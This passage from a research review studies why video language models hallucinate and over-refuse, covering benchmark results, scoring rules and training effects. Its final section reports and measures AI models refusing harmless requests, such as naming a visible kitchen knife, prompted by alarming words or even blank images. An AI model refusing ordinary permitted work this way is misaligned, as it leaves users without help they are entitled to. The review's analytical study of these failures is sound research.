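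The melon example is weaker evidence for learned expectations than it seems. If the explosion fell between two sampled frames, the model received pictures of a gun and an undamaged melon, and "the bullet missed" would be a sensible inference. Ruling this out requires checking that the sampled frames include the explosion.

No model got much more than half of the questions right. The best were Qwen2.5-VL-32B with 51.4% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 51.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 49.8%, InternVL3-14B 46.7%, GPT-4o 45.5% and the original Video-LLaMA from 2023 45.0%. GPT-4 graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 99% of a sample of 200.

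These scores are low partly because the experts looked for questions that models get wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-32B also scored higher on common-sense reasoning (58.0%), where learned expectations should cause the most errors, than on counting the things in the scene (54.6%) or on changes over time (40.7%). Errors in counting and tracking changes look more like failures of perception. The benchmark has no matching set of ordinary videos, so it cannot show how much of the error comes from the impossible content.

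Reasoning step by step could make this problem worse if each step draws on common sense instead of the frames. Li, Wu and colleagues report this effect, but their numbers are mixed. Video-R1 scored 50.8% with short answers and 48.3% when it reasoned first, whereas VideoChat-R1's score rose slightly, from 44.2% to 45.3%. More clearly, neither model beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from which both derive, so their extra training in reasoning on real videos did not help with impossible ones.

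### HAVEN and its three causes

Gao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Hallucination of Large Multimodal Models in Video Understanding*, compared expectations with other causes in a single benchmark, HAVEN. Its 6,497 questions cover three supposed causes of hallucination, and within each cause they concern objects, scenes or events:

- *Conflict with prior knowledge*: the video contradicts what the model learned in training (4,611 questions).
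- *In-context conflict*: the question, the answer options and the video do not fit together, so the right reply is "I don't know" or "no answer" (580 questions).
- *Capability deficiencies*: the question needs a skill that models often lack, mainly counting (1,306 questions).

Gao and colleagues list one of their 16 models as "Video-LLaMA-2-13B", and their appendix describes VideoLLaMA 2, the 2024 model, with its convolutional connector and eight frames per video. They almost certainly tested an older model, the version of the first Video-LLaMA built on Llama 2. VideoLLaMA 2 never came in a 13-billion-parameter size, and the developers' list of versions, on DAMO-NLP-SG's *VideoLLaMA2 7B Base* page, has only 7B, 8x7B and 72B. The files with the 13B name, Alibaba DAMO Academy's *Video-LLaMA-2-13B-Finetuned*, belong to a collection titled "The first edition of VideoLLaMA". The project's release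 notes, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *Video-LLaMA* page, date this older version to August 2023 and the launch of VideoLLaMA 2 to June 2024. The score of 26.97%, the lowest of the 16, is therefore almost certainly not evidence about VideoLLaMA 2.

The table gives accuracy for each cause, averaged over objects, scenes and events according to the number of questions.

| Model | Conflict with prior knowledge | In-context conflict | Capability | All questions |
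|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley-Eagle-7B | 67.7% | 20.7% | 56.6% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.6% | 61.9% | 62.3% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.4% | 14.0% | 51.5% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 53.0% | 12.2% | 40.4% | 46.9% |
| Video-LLaMA-2-13B (2023) | 31.4% | 12.1% | 17.8% | 27.0% |

The four open models scored highest on conflicts with prior knowledge (first column), where one might expect the lowest scores if expectations were the main source of error. They did far worse when the right reply was that there is no answer, which has more to do with abstention than with expectations. Only GPT-4o-mini scored lowest on the conflicts with prior knowledge.

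The comparison is rough, though, because the questions differ in difficulty and format across causes. Each question is also labelled with the cause its writers had in mind, which may not be why a model gets it wrong. For example, a model can fail a "prior conflict" question because it missed the object. As in VideoHallu, there is no set of similar questions where the video agrees with expectations.

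HAVEN also offers a way to detect answering habits. It includes each yes/no question in two versions, one with "yes" as the right answer and one with "no". Its bias score is the share of pairs on which a model is inconsistent, which seems to mean that the model gives the same answer to both versions and so gets one right and the other wrong. The score was 34.1% for GPT-4o-mini, 48.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 66.5% for the older Video-LLaMA. Some of this inconsistency may reflect an expectation about the scene, but a plain preference for "yes" or "no" would have the same effect.

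Longer questions lowered accuracy. Gao and colleagues suggest that the extra text draws attention away from the video, which would fit the idea that text influences answers more than the frames do, though longer questions may simply be harder. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 0.7 to 4.8 points in all three models they tested. This result does not contradict VideoHallu, because the clips were mostly real and common sense is usually reliable for real clips.

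Most HAVEN clips are shorter than 20 seconds, and the other two benchmarks also use short videos. *Elv-halluc* accepts that strong language priors, missing frames and biases from the visual encoder cause most hallucinations in short videos. But it argues that this list is too simple, and it examines errors in long videos.

### Questions that need outside knowledge

Many questions about videos cannot be answered without learned associations. For example, footage of a temple does not show who gave the surrounding peninsula its name. To answer such a question, the model has to combine what the video shows with what it learned in training, and it can make factual errors as well as faithfulness errors.

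Cao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Video SimpleQA*, tested this combination with 1,504 questions about 1,079 videos from Wikimedia Commons. GPT-4o drafted the questions, and human annotators watched the videos, revised the drafts and checked the answers against sources such as Wikipedia. Each question had to meet six criteria:

- It needs both the video and outside knowledge. "What color is the insect in the video?" fails, because the video alone answers it.
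- It asks for a fact, not a guess or an opinion.
- It has a single answer that does not change over time, so the wording is "which year" and not "when".
- The answer is short, on average little more than one word.
- It takes several facts to answer.
- It depends on one or more stretches of the video, not on a particular frame.

The published version of *Video SimpleQA* (2026) includes a question about a video that shows a tourist attraction. It asks who coined the name of the peninsula where the capital of the attraction's country lies. The answers to the successive steps are Greece, Athens, the Balkan Peninsula and the geographer August Zeune. The researchers also asked each step as a separate question.

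The F-score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and the share of attempted questions that it answers correctly, so a wrong answer lowers the score more than an abstention does. The table gives the F-score for people and for nine of the 33 models.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with reference works | 87.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 90.6% |
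| People without reference works | 59.0% | 18.5% | 22.5% | 66.5% |
| o3 | 66.3% | 33.6% | 0.1% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.2% | 34.3% | 4.5% | 62.6% |
| GPT-4o | 47.7% | 45.9% | 6.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 38.7% | 57.3% | 4.0% | 39.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24.7% | 71.2% | 4.1% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 32.7% | 59.0% | 8.3% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 22.4% | 69.4% | 8.2% | 23.4% |
| InternVL3-78B | 33.7% | 65.6% | 0.7% | 33.8% |
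| InternVL3-8B | 23.3% | 75.2% | 1.5% | 23.5% |

OpenAI's o3 had the best score when the paper appeared, and it matched people who worked from memory. The human scores come from five participants and a sample of 200 questions. Of the three families' 2024 models, Cao and colleagues tested only Qwen2-VL, not VideoLLaMA 2 or InternVL2. Size mattered more than generation. Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised the score by 10.8 points in Qwen2-VL and 14.2 in Qwen2.5-VL, while going from Qwen2-VL to Qwen2.5-VL raised it by at most 5.3 points.

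Two details of the design may have favoured o3. First, o3 also served as the model judge, although the ranking of five models stayed the same when the researchers tried other judges. Second, the researchers had removed every question that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-VL-Max all answered correctly, so those four models lost only correct answers.

These scores predate newer models, whose published figures are for a revised test, VideoSimpleQA-v2. ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's parent company, lists scores of 65.0 for one version of its Seed2.0 Lite model and 69.0 for a later one. Without o3's score on the revised test, these figures do not show how much has changed.

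Cao and colleagues also asked models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. They grouped the answers into ten-point bands and calculated the accuracy of each band. For every model except o3, accuracy was mostly below the stated confidence. Strong expectations would produce this overconfidence, as in the melon example, where the model gave 79% to a false answer. But a stated confidence is also generated text, and a model may write "90" because people who answer questions usually sound sure.

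Scores rose when the researchers gave models information from a search tool. GPT-4o extracted the key names and terms from the video and the question, the tool looked them up, and the model under test received the results along with the question. The F-score rose from 35.6% to 58.8% for Claude Sonnet 4, from 39.9% to 57.0% for Qwen-VL-Max, from 49.3% to 61.3% for GPT-4o and from 62.6% to 66.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. o3 gained only 2.7 points. Answering took about twice as long with the search step.

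GPT-4o chose the search terms for all the models, so Claude Sonnet 4 also received GPT-4o's identification of what was in the video. Its gain of 23 points therefore reflects both better knowledge and better recognition, and cannot be attributed to missing knowledge alone. GPT-4o's own gain of 12 points is a better estimate of what knowledge adds, because no stronger model identified the video's contents for it. Choosing the best of several attempts or revising their own answers gave the models no new information and did not consistently improve their results.

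### Recognition as the bottleneck

The same data also provide good evidence for the view that perception is to blame. When Cao and colleagues asked each step as a separate question, most models had trouble at the beginning, where they have to recognise the object or event in the video. The table shows F-scores for the 469 questions with three steps.

| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole question |
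|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 64.9% | 94.5% | 90.5% | 74.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.4% | 81.7% | 59.5% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o | 55.0% | 88.0% | 87.4% | 56.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 42.6% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7% | 83.3% | 76.1% | 54.6% |

Once a question names the country, as in "What is the capital of Greece?", it no longer depends on the video, and the models usually know the answer. This suggests that their knowledge of the world is mostly sound and that they have trouble connecting it to what the video shows. The models show the same weakness at the start of the 107 four-step questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception in both sets, scoring lowest on the last step. Missing knowledge is unlikely to explain why it scored 28.3% on that step of the four-step questions but 69.8% on the whole questions.

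Other results also support the perception explanation. More frames improved the scores of o3 and both Gemini 2.5 models, though Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest with ten. In a sample of 200 questions, the F-score was 59.7% when the answer depended on less than ten seconds of video and 46.8% when it depended on more than a minute.

Learned expectations also affect the results in the last column, however. All five models did better on the whole question than on its first step, so they sometimes reached the right answer after failing to recognise what the video showed. Cao and colleagues describe o3 naming the wrong kata, a set sequence of movements, when asked about a karate video. It still answered the whole question correctly, because the answer was Japan for either kata. Associating karate with Japan was enough to answer correctly here, but the same shortcut would have produced a hallucination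 for a karate video where the answer was not Japan.

The first step also tests knowledge. To name the country of a tourist attraction, a model must see the building clearly and have learned what that building looks like. Cao and colleagues treat o3's failure to recognise the film *Caminandes: Llama Drama* as a gap in its factual knowledge, although recognising the film also requires identifying what is on the screen. Asking the models to describe the scene before naming it would help to separate poor sight from missing knowledge, because a model that described the llama correctly but could not name the film would have seen enough to recognise it.

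## The view that models are trained and scored to answer rather than abstain

A third explanation for wrong answers is that models learn in training to answer rather than abstain. The first two, missing frames and learned expectations, do not explain why a model fails to abstain. Developers mostly train models on questions that have answers and compare them on tests that give no credit for abstaining, so a model that always answers scores higher than one that abstains when uncertain.

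In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the general case for this view. They compare language models to students taking an exam, who get nothing for leaving a hard question blank but may earn a point by guessing. Outside school, people learn that confident mistakes have consequences, but developers keep judging language models by tests scored like exams.

### What each scoring rule rewards

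Under plain accuracy, a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns none. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used language model benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

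The F-score, which Cao and colleagues used for Video SimpleQA, discourages some guesses. If C is the number of correct answers, N the number of questions and A the number of attempted questions, then

F = 2C ÷ (N + A).

One more guess adds p to C on average and 1 to A. The score rises if

(C + p) ÷ (N + A + 1) > C ÷ (N + A), which simplifies to p > C ÷ (N + A) = F/2.

A guess therefore raises the F-score on average when its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. This threshold is lower for weaker models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 25.3% on Video SimpleQA, so any guess with more than about a 13% chance of being right would have helped it. The threshold never exceeds 50%, so even under this rule a random guess on a yes/no question helps any model with an F-score below 100%.

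A penalty for errors can set the threshold anywhere. If a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention scores zero, a guess is worth p − (1 − p)L on average. To make guessing pay only above a confidence of t, Kalai and colleagues set

L = t ÷ (1 − t).

A 50% threshold requires a penalty of 1 point, and a 90% threshold requires a penalty of 9. The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but the formula yields 3.

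Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on the other 20. The table shows its score if it abstains, and its score if it instead guesses on all of those 20 questions and gets 5 or 8 right.

| Scoring rule | Abstains on 20 | Guesses, 5 right | Guesses, 8 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 65% | 68% |
| F-score | 66.7% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| Penalty of 1 point per error | 40 | 30 | 36 |
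| Penalty of 3 points per error | 0 | −40 | −28 |

Guessing raises accuracy whether the guesses are right 25% or 40% of the time. The F-score has a threshold of 33.3%, so it falls in the first case and rises in the second. With either penalty, guessing lowers the score in both cases.

Two OpenAI models show the same effect on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions without video. OpenAI's web page about this research, *why language models hallucinate*, reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on only 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. Its accuracy was two points higher, but it made almost three times as many errors. The F-score is higher for gpt-5-thinking-mini, at 29.7% compared with 24.1% for o4-mini. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, the scores per 100 questions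 would be −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini and −51 for o4-mini.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a way to reduce such errors. They had four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. All four models made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers. A developer who wanted to rank high on accuracy would therefore have a reason not to use this method.

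### How models learn to answer

A ranking can affect a model's weights only indirectly, by influencing which data, methods and versions a developer chooses. Kalai and colleagues infer this effect from the incentives and do not measure it in training. Training questions affect video language models more directly. Yoon and colleagues point out that these questions usually come from the content of the video itself, so every question has an answer. Training on those answers gives a model many examples of what a cat in a video looks like, but none of what to write when a question mentions a cat that isn't there.

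Later training may add to the habit. Many developers use human ratings to train a reward model, which scores the language model's answers during further training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and how reward models learn this preference. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, provide some evidence that this training affects confidence. The model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

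Errors also have a source that precedes all of this. Kalai and colleagues prove that a language model fitted to text will produce some false statements even if the text contains none. They turn the model into a classifier by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and test it on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. Then

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of misclassification − V/E − δ,

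where V and E are the numbers of plausible statements that are valid and false, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, which is usually little after this first stage of training. Facts without a pattern are hard to classify, so models will often get them wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, one should expect false answers to at least 20% of birthday questions.

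This result explains where factual errors come from, but they are not inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues note that a system could answer only the questions covered by a database and a calculator, reply "I don't know" to all others, and never hallucinate. Whether a model abstains when it lacks an answer therefore depends on the later stages of training.

### Questions about things that are not in the video

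Yoon and colleagues tested whether training can change the habit of answering rather than abstaining. The model that denied there was a cat and then named its breed evidently had enough information to reject the question about breed. This fits the view that it had never learned to do so.

To produce such questions in bulk, Yoon and colleagues took videos with written descriptions and changed one detail in each description. They replaced an object, a relation between objects, or an attribute such as a colour with something of the same kind, so the description still sounded natural. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote a question about the altered description and a reply explaining why it cannot be answered from the real video. For the kitchen clip, changing "holds the melon" to "cuts the melon" might lead to the question "What does the person use to cut the melon?" The dataset, UVQA, has 30,000 training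 questions and 300 test questions that people checked by hand. Nearly all the questions have false premises, so UVQA provides little evidence about how models handle questions like whether the melon is ripe.

For training, the researchers added 30,000 answerable questions, and for testing, 300 from ActivityNet-QA. They measured the change in each model with three scores:

- *Excessive refusal* is the share of answerable questions the model used to get right that it now declines. Lower is better.
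- *Permissiveness* is the share of answerable questions the model used to decline that it now tries to answer.
- *Discretion* is the share of unanswerable questions the model used to answer that it now declines.

They trained three models, none from the VideoLLaMA 2, InternVL2 or Qwen-VL families, in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce good replies, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches it to favour the better of two replies. Accuracy in the table covers all 600 test questions, and declining to answer again counts as correct only if the model gives the right reason.

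| Model and training | Excessive refusal | Permissiveness | Discretion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA, original | – | – | – | 24% |
| Video-LLaVA, fine-tuned | 50% | 55% | 66% | 47% |
| Video-LLaVA, DPO | 14% | 61% | 59% | 49% |
| VideoChat2, original | – | – | – | 22% |
| VideoChat2, fine-tuned | 25% | 25% | 85% | 51% |
| VideoChat2, DPO | 9% | 46% | 71% | 54% |
| VLM-RLAIF, original | – | – | – | 25% |
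| VLM-RLAIF, fine-tuned | 10% | 37% | 67% | 52% |
| VLM-RLAIF, DPO | 8% | 50% | 64% | 53% |

Accuracy roughly doubled in every model, and almost all of the gain came from unanswerable questions. The original VLM-RLAIF got about half of the answerable questions right and none of the unanswerable ones. After DPO, it still got about half of the answerable questions right, but it also got about 55% of the unanswerable ones right. As the view predicts, the model became much better at abstaining without any clear improvement in answering questions about the videos.

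However, the models may have learned partly to recognise a style of question. GPT-4 Turbo wrote all the unanswerable training questions, while the answerable ones came from another dataset, so the wording alone could indicate which ones to decline. Yoon and colleagues also tried 100 unanswerable questions that people had written about videos from a different source. With DPO, discretion was 40% for Video-LLaVA and 43% for VLM-RLAIF, compared with 59% and 64% on the original test. Much, but not all, of the ability carried over. A stricter test would be to ask the same question about two videos, only one of which contains the answer.

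Telling the models that they could decline barely helped. The researchers added an instruction to say so, and explain why, if the question could not be answered from the video. VLM-RLAIF then declined 6% of the unanswerable questions it had previously answered. LLaVA-Video declined 3% in its 7-billion-parameter version and 7% in its 72-billion-parameter version, so being much larger hardly helped it to abstain.

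Splitting up the question worked better. GPT-4 Turbo turned each question into several simple ones, such as whether the video contains a cat, and the researchers treated the original question as unanswerable if the model being tested replied "no" to any of them. This improved the results without any training, so the models could recognise at least some of the false premises when asked about them directly. The improvement was smaller than from training on UVQA, though, and evaluation cost six times as much.

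### Questions whose evidence is missing

*VirtueBench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models abstain when a question's premise is true but they do not receive the evidence needed to answer it. The researchers took questions from six long-video benchmarks, removed the answer options, and discarded any that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer from a single random frame or from general knowledge. They sampled each video at 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 frames, as far as its length allowed. For each set of frames, human annotators recorded either the correct answer or that the video does not provide enough information, so the same question can be unanswerable with 64 frames but answerable with 1,024.

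Yu and colleagues tested 25 models on the benchmark, which has 1,328 items. In the prompt, they instructed the models not to guess if the frames did not contain enough information. They used GPT-4o to classify each reply as an abstention, a correct answer or an incorrect answer. The table shows some of the results with 64 frames.

| Model | Answerable questions: correct | Unanswerable questions: abstained | All questions |
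|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-72B | 40.8% | 1.0% | 25.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 38.6% | 5.7% | 26.0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 44.7% | 0.6% | 27.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.5% | 53.3% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 30.1% | 80.2% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.3% | 36.3% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 45.0% | 60.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 45.7% | 71.0% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 33.5% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.5% | 58.0% | 59.0% |

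InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B got almost the same share of answerable questions right, but Qwen3-VL-32B abstained about a hundred times as often when the evidence was missing. A difference in visual perception is unlikely to explain this gap. Model size does not explain it either, since the larger LLaVA-Video-72B, which uses a Qwen2 language model, almost never abstained.

These differences support the idea that answering rather than abstaining is a trained habit, but they count against blaming it mostly on rankings. All of these developers compete on benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining, yet their models' abstention rates range from almost zero to 80%, so each developer's training must matter a great deal.

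The most direct evidence comes from changing the prompt. When Yu and colleagues removed the instruction not to guess, abstention on unanswerable questions fell by nearly half in most of the models that had abstained with it. In Qwen3-VL, it fell even more in the versions that reason before answering than in the ordinary ones. The frames and weights were the same, so the difference must come from how the model treats its uncertainty. However, an instruction helps only if training has already made abstention a likely reply. LLaVA-Video, for example, hardly ever abstained with either Yu and colleagues' prompt or Yoon and colleagues' similar one.

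Newer models do not always abstain more. GPT-5 abstained less than half as often as GPT-4o on the unanswerable questions, though it got many more of the answerable ones right. Reasoning before answering often increased abstention, with a rate of 19.8% in the chat version of GPT-5 and 33.5% in GPT-5 itself. In Qwen3-VL-32B, however, reasoning lowered the rate from 60.2% to 43.1%.

Yu and colleagues also report that overall accuracy tends to fall as models receive more frames, which they interpret as a sign that models struggle with long inputs. Part of the drop occurs because fewer questions are unanswerable when more frames are provided. Based on a calculation from the published scores, about 38% of the items are unanswerable with 64 frames but only 15% with 1,024, so a model that often abstains has fewer chances to earn credit. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's overall accuracy fell from 49.3% to 31.5%,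 and about two thirds of that drop would have occurred even if its accuracy on each type of question had stayed the same.

Models also do poorly at declining questions during a conversation. *MT-Video-Bench* (Pan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on six skills in conversations about videos, and declining unanswerable questions was the weakest skill for 22 of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% on it, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 43.2%, InternVL3.5-8B without reasoning 33.0%, and VideoLLaMA3-7B 29.3%. An automatic grader checks each reply against five yes/no criteria, so a reply can earn partial credit and the scores are not abstention rates. This may be why LLaVA-Video-7B scored 39.1% here but abstained on only 0.4% of VirtueBench's unanswerable questions when given 64 frames.

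### Choosing "I cannot determine this"

Models might abstain more if they were explicitly offered the option. *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 129 multiple-choice questions about the order in which a named character changes outfits during an episode of the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*. The models saw 16 frames, about one every 73 seconds. InternVL2-8B got 38.0% right, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 37.2% and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B 23.3%, compared with 20% for guessing.

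The five options already included "I don't know", but the models rarely chose it. The researchers then added a sixth option, "I cannot determine this from the video". InternVL2 chose it for four of the 129 questions (3.1%), Qwen2.5-VL for 11.6%, and LLaVA-NeXT-Video for none. Qwen2.5-VL's abstentions were somewhat useful, since its accuracy on the questions it answered rose by 5.8 points. InternVL2's accuracy did not clearly change, so there is no sign that it abstained on the questions it was most likely to get wrong.

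Some of this reluctance may come from a preference for certain letters. InternVL2 chose option E for 42% of the original questions, although E was right for only 24%, and LLaVA-NeXT-Video chose A for about 70%. A model with such a preference may ignore a new option F regardless of its content. But the models also rarely chose "I don't know" when it appeared at different positions among the first five options.

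The format of the question also matters. When Al-Ratrout and colleagues asked the same kind of question without options, 31% of Qwen2.5-VL's failures were explicit refusals to answer. A list of options seems to encourage Qwen2.5-VL to guess, as one would expect of a model that has learned to take tests. Removing the options did not stop InternVL2 from inventing answers, and 72% of its failures were descriptions of outfits that did not match the real ones.

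### Why abstaining more is not enough

Better incentives can only prevent errors when the model assigns its answer a low enough probability. In the earlier kitchen example, the model gave "slices the melon" a probability of 79%. A model that used this figure to decide whether to answer would do so even with a penalty of 3 points per error, because answering raises the expected score whenever the probability of being correct is above 75%. Scoring rules do not change the visual information available to the model, but they could still be useful in training if penalties for confident errors teach it to lower its confidence in such cases.

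A model can also abstain too much. One that answered "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. On VirtueBench, it would get every unanswerable question right and score about 38% overall with 64 frames, which is higher than 14 of the 25 models scored. A high abstention rate on unanswerable questions is therefore impressive only if the model rarely abstains on answerable ones. Yu and colleagues' tables do not separate wrong answers from unnecessary abstentions on answerable questions, so Qwen2.5-VL-72B's 80% on unanswerable questions may partly reflect a general tendency to abstain. It got only 30% of the answerable questions right, fewer than the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B.

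How heavily a test should penalise wrong answers depends on how serious an error would be. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the model in the example above, with 60 right answers and 20 wrong ones, scores zero, the same as a model that never answers. That may be fair for questions about the load limit of a lift, but not for questions about the meaning of an acronym. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a test can check whether a model becomes more cautious as the penalty rises. Most users do not say how serious an error would be, however, so a model would still need a sensible default level of caution.

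An example from Yu and colleagues shows how hard it is to balance answering and abstaining. A question about the founder of Gucci and his grandsons depends on a family tree shown in the video. With 64 frames, only fragments of the tree are visible, and Qwen3-VL-32B correctly declined to answer. The chat version of GPT-5 gave the right number, probably from general knowledge. VirtueBench counts this as an error, although many users would be happy with the answer. With 1,024 frames, the whole tree is visible, and Gemini 2.5 Flash worked out the correct answer, four, but Qwen3-VL-32B still declined.

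## Why harmless questions are refused as illegal or unsafe

Qwen3-VL-32B declined to count the grandsons of Gucci's founder because fragments of a family tree did not give it enough evidence. The melon and the knife in the kitchen clip are plainly visible to the model that refuses to name them, so more frames or a better reward for abstaining would not obviously prevent its over-refusal.

There are four main explanations for such refusals:

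- *Surface cues*: safety training makes the model react to words such as "kill" or "shoot", or to a weapon in view.
- *The visual input itself*: adding any picture changes how readily the model refuses, whatever the picture shows.
- *Misreading*: the model mistakes a harmless scene or request for a harmful one.
- *A separate filter*: software outside the language model blocks the question or the reply.

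If surface cues cause the refusals, the model should refuse questions that contain alarming words even when their meaning is clearly harmless. If the visual input itself causes them, even a blank picture should change the refusal rate. If the model misreads the context, explaining the context in words should reduce refusals. If a separate filter blocks the questions, it would probably leave an error message or an empty reply, and retraining the language model would not stop the refusals.

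### One count from video

No published video benchmark appears to measure over-refusal in VideoLLaMA 2, InternVL2 or the Qwen-VL models, and there seems to be no well-documented case of it in VideoLLaMA 2 or InternVL2. Researchers have measured over-refusal rates in newer Qwen and InternVL models for text, images and audio. For video, there are individual examples, such as GPT-4 declining questions about simulated videos in the early comparison with Gemini Pro, and one count of refusals by GPT-4o.

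In *Can Vision-Language Models Answer Face to Face Questions in the Real-World?*, Pourreza, Dagli and colleagues (2025) collected 2,900 clips, averaging about five seconds, in which people film a scene and ask something about it aloud, such as how many times they clapped. Reviewers checked every clip and excluded inappropriate content. GPT-4o received four frames of each clip with the question, and it declined 76 of the questions (2.6%) with the label "ResponsibleAIPolicyViolation".

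Pourreza and colleagues think these refusals came from GPT-4o itself, which misclassified the clips. But the replies had an error label and no text, whereas a language model normally writes a sentence saying that it is refusing. A separate filter therefore seems more likely. Running the same clips with any such filter switched off would show whether it caused the refusals.

The refusals counted as wrong answers, which lowered GPT-4o's score to 58.8%, just below Qwen3-VL-8B's 60.1%. Without the 76 refused questions, GPT-4o would have scored 60.3%. The researchers also tested VideoLLaMA 2 and Qwen2.5-VL but did not report refusal counts for them.

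The 2.6% rate applies to ordinary questions. Most of the rates below are much higher because researchers chose the requests to provoke refusals, so these rates do not measure how often users encounter the problem.

### Alarming words and objects

The surface-cue explanation comes from research on text. In 2025, Cui and colleagues published OR-Bench, a benchmark that includes harmless but risky-sounding requests, such as how to create a convincing online persona for a harmless prank. They concluded that models judged such requests by keywords and had trouble with context and intent. They also found that several defences against misuse made models refuse more harmless requests.

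Later work on text models suggests how training produces this effect. To make a model safe, developers typically train it on harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary instructions. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models this way, including Qwen2.5-7B, using 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. Qwen2.5-7B learned to refuse more than 90% of harmful requests, but it also refused more than 20% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process.

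The two refusal rates rose together during training. Lu and colleagues explain this by the effect that training on one request has on others. When the model learns to refuse a request x, its probability of refusing another request x′ changes roughly in proportion to their similarity K:

change in P(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures how similarly training on each of two requests would change the model's weights. It stayed high throughout between harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful, so ordinary safety training did not separate the two groups. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing even a plain request to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10% during the early and middle phases of training.

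Finished text models show a similar overlap. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to tell malicious requests from ordinary ones by the model's internal states. The probe classified harmless requests from OR-Bench much like the malicious ones. However, the ordinary requests it was trained on came from a general collection of instructions, so it may have learned to detect dangerous topics rather than malicious intent. The model could still contain information about the user's intent that the probe missed.

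The closest image-based test to the kitchen knife case is MOSSBench, a set of 300 harmless requests with pictures containing certain details that tend to trigger refusals. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) found in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* that Qwen3-VL-8B refused 15.3% of these requests, while VisionReasoner-7B, which builds on Qwen2.5-VL, refused 2.3%.

*DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) tested how models respond to alarming text inside images. The researchers made 1,200 images of harmful instructions and 1,200 of similar but harmless ones, such as how to make a cake instead of a bomb. The request was always "Describe the image." When the text was harmful, GPT-4.1 refused 70.4% of the time, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 20.9%, Qwen2.5-VL-72B 7.6% and GPT-5 2.8%. When the text was harmless, none of the four models refused more than 0.6% of the time.

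The request and the type of picture stayed the same, so the harmful words must have caused nearly all of these refusals. Some of the refusals may not have been mistakes, because a full description of the picture would repeat the harmful instruction. A video that shows a sign or a page with dangerous instructions could raise the same problem, but a video that shows a kitchen knife does not, because naming the knife gives no dangerous information.

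### A blank image is enough

Surface cues cannot explain why adding a blank image to an otherwise unchanged request changes refusals. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent 17 open models 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful text requests from OR-Bench, each with and without a plain white image. No request mentioned an image. They tested five of the models with reasoning both off and on, which makes 22 settings.

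To separate general caution from the ability to recognise harm, the researchers used signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes/no decisions. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The function z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

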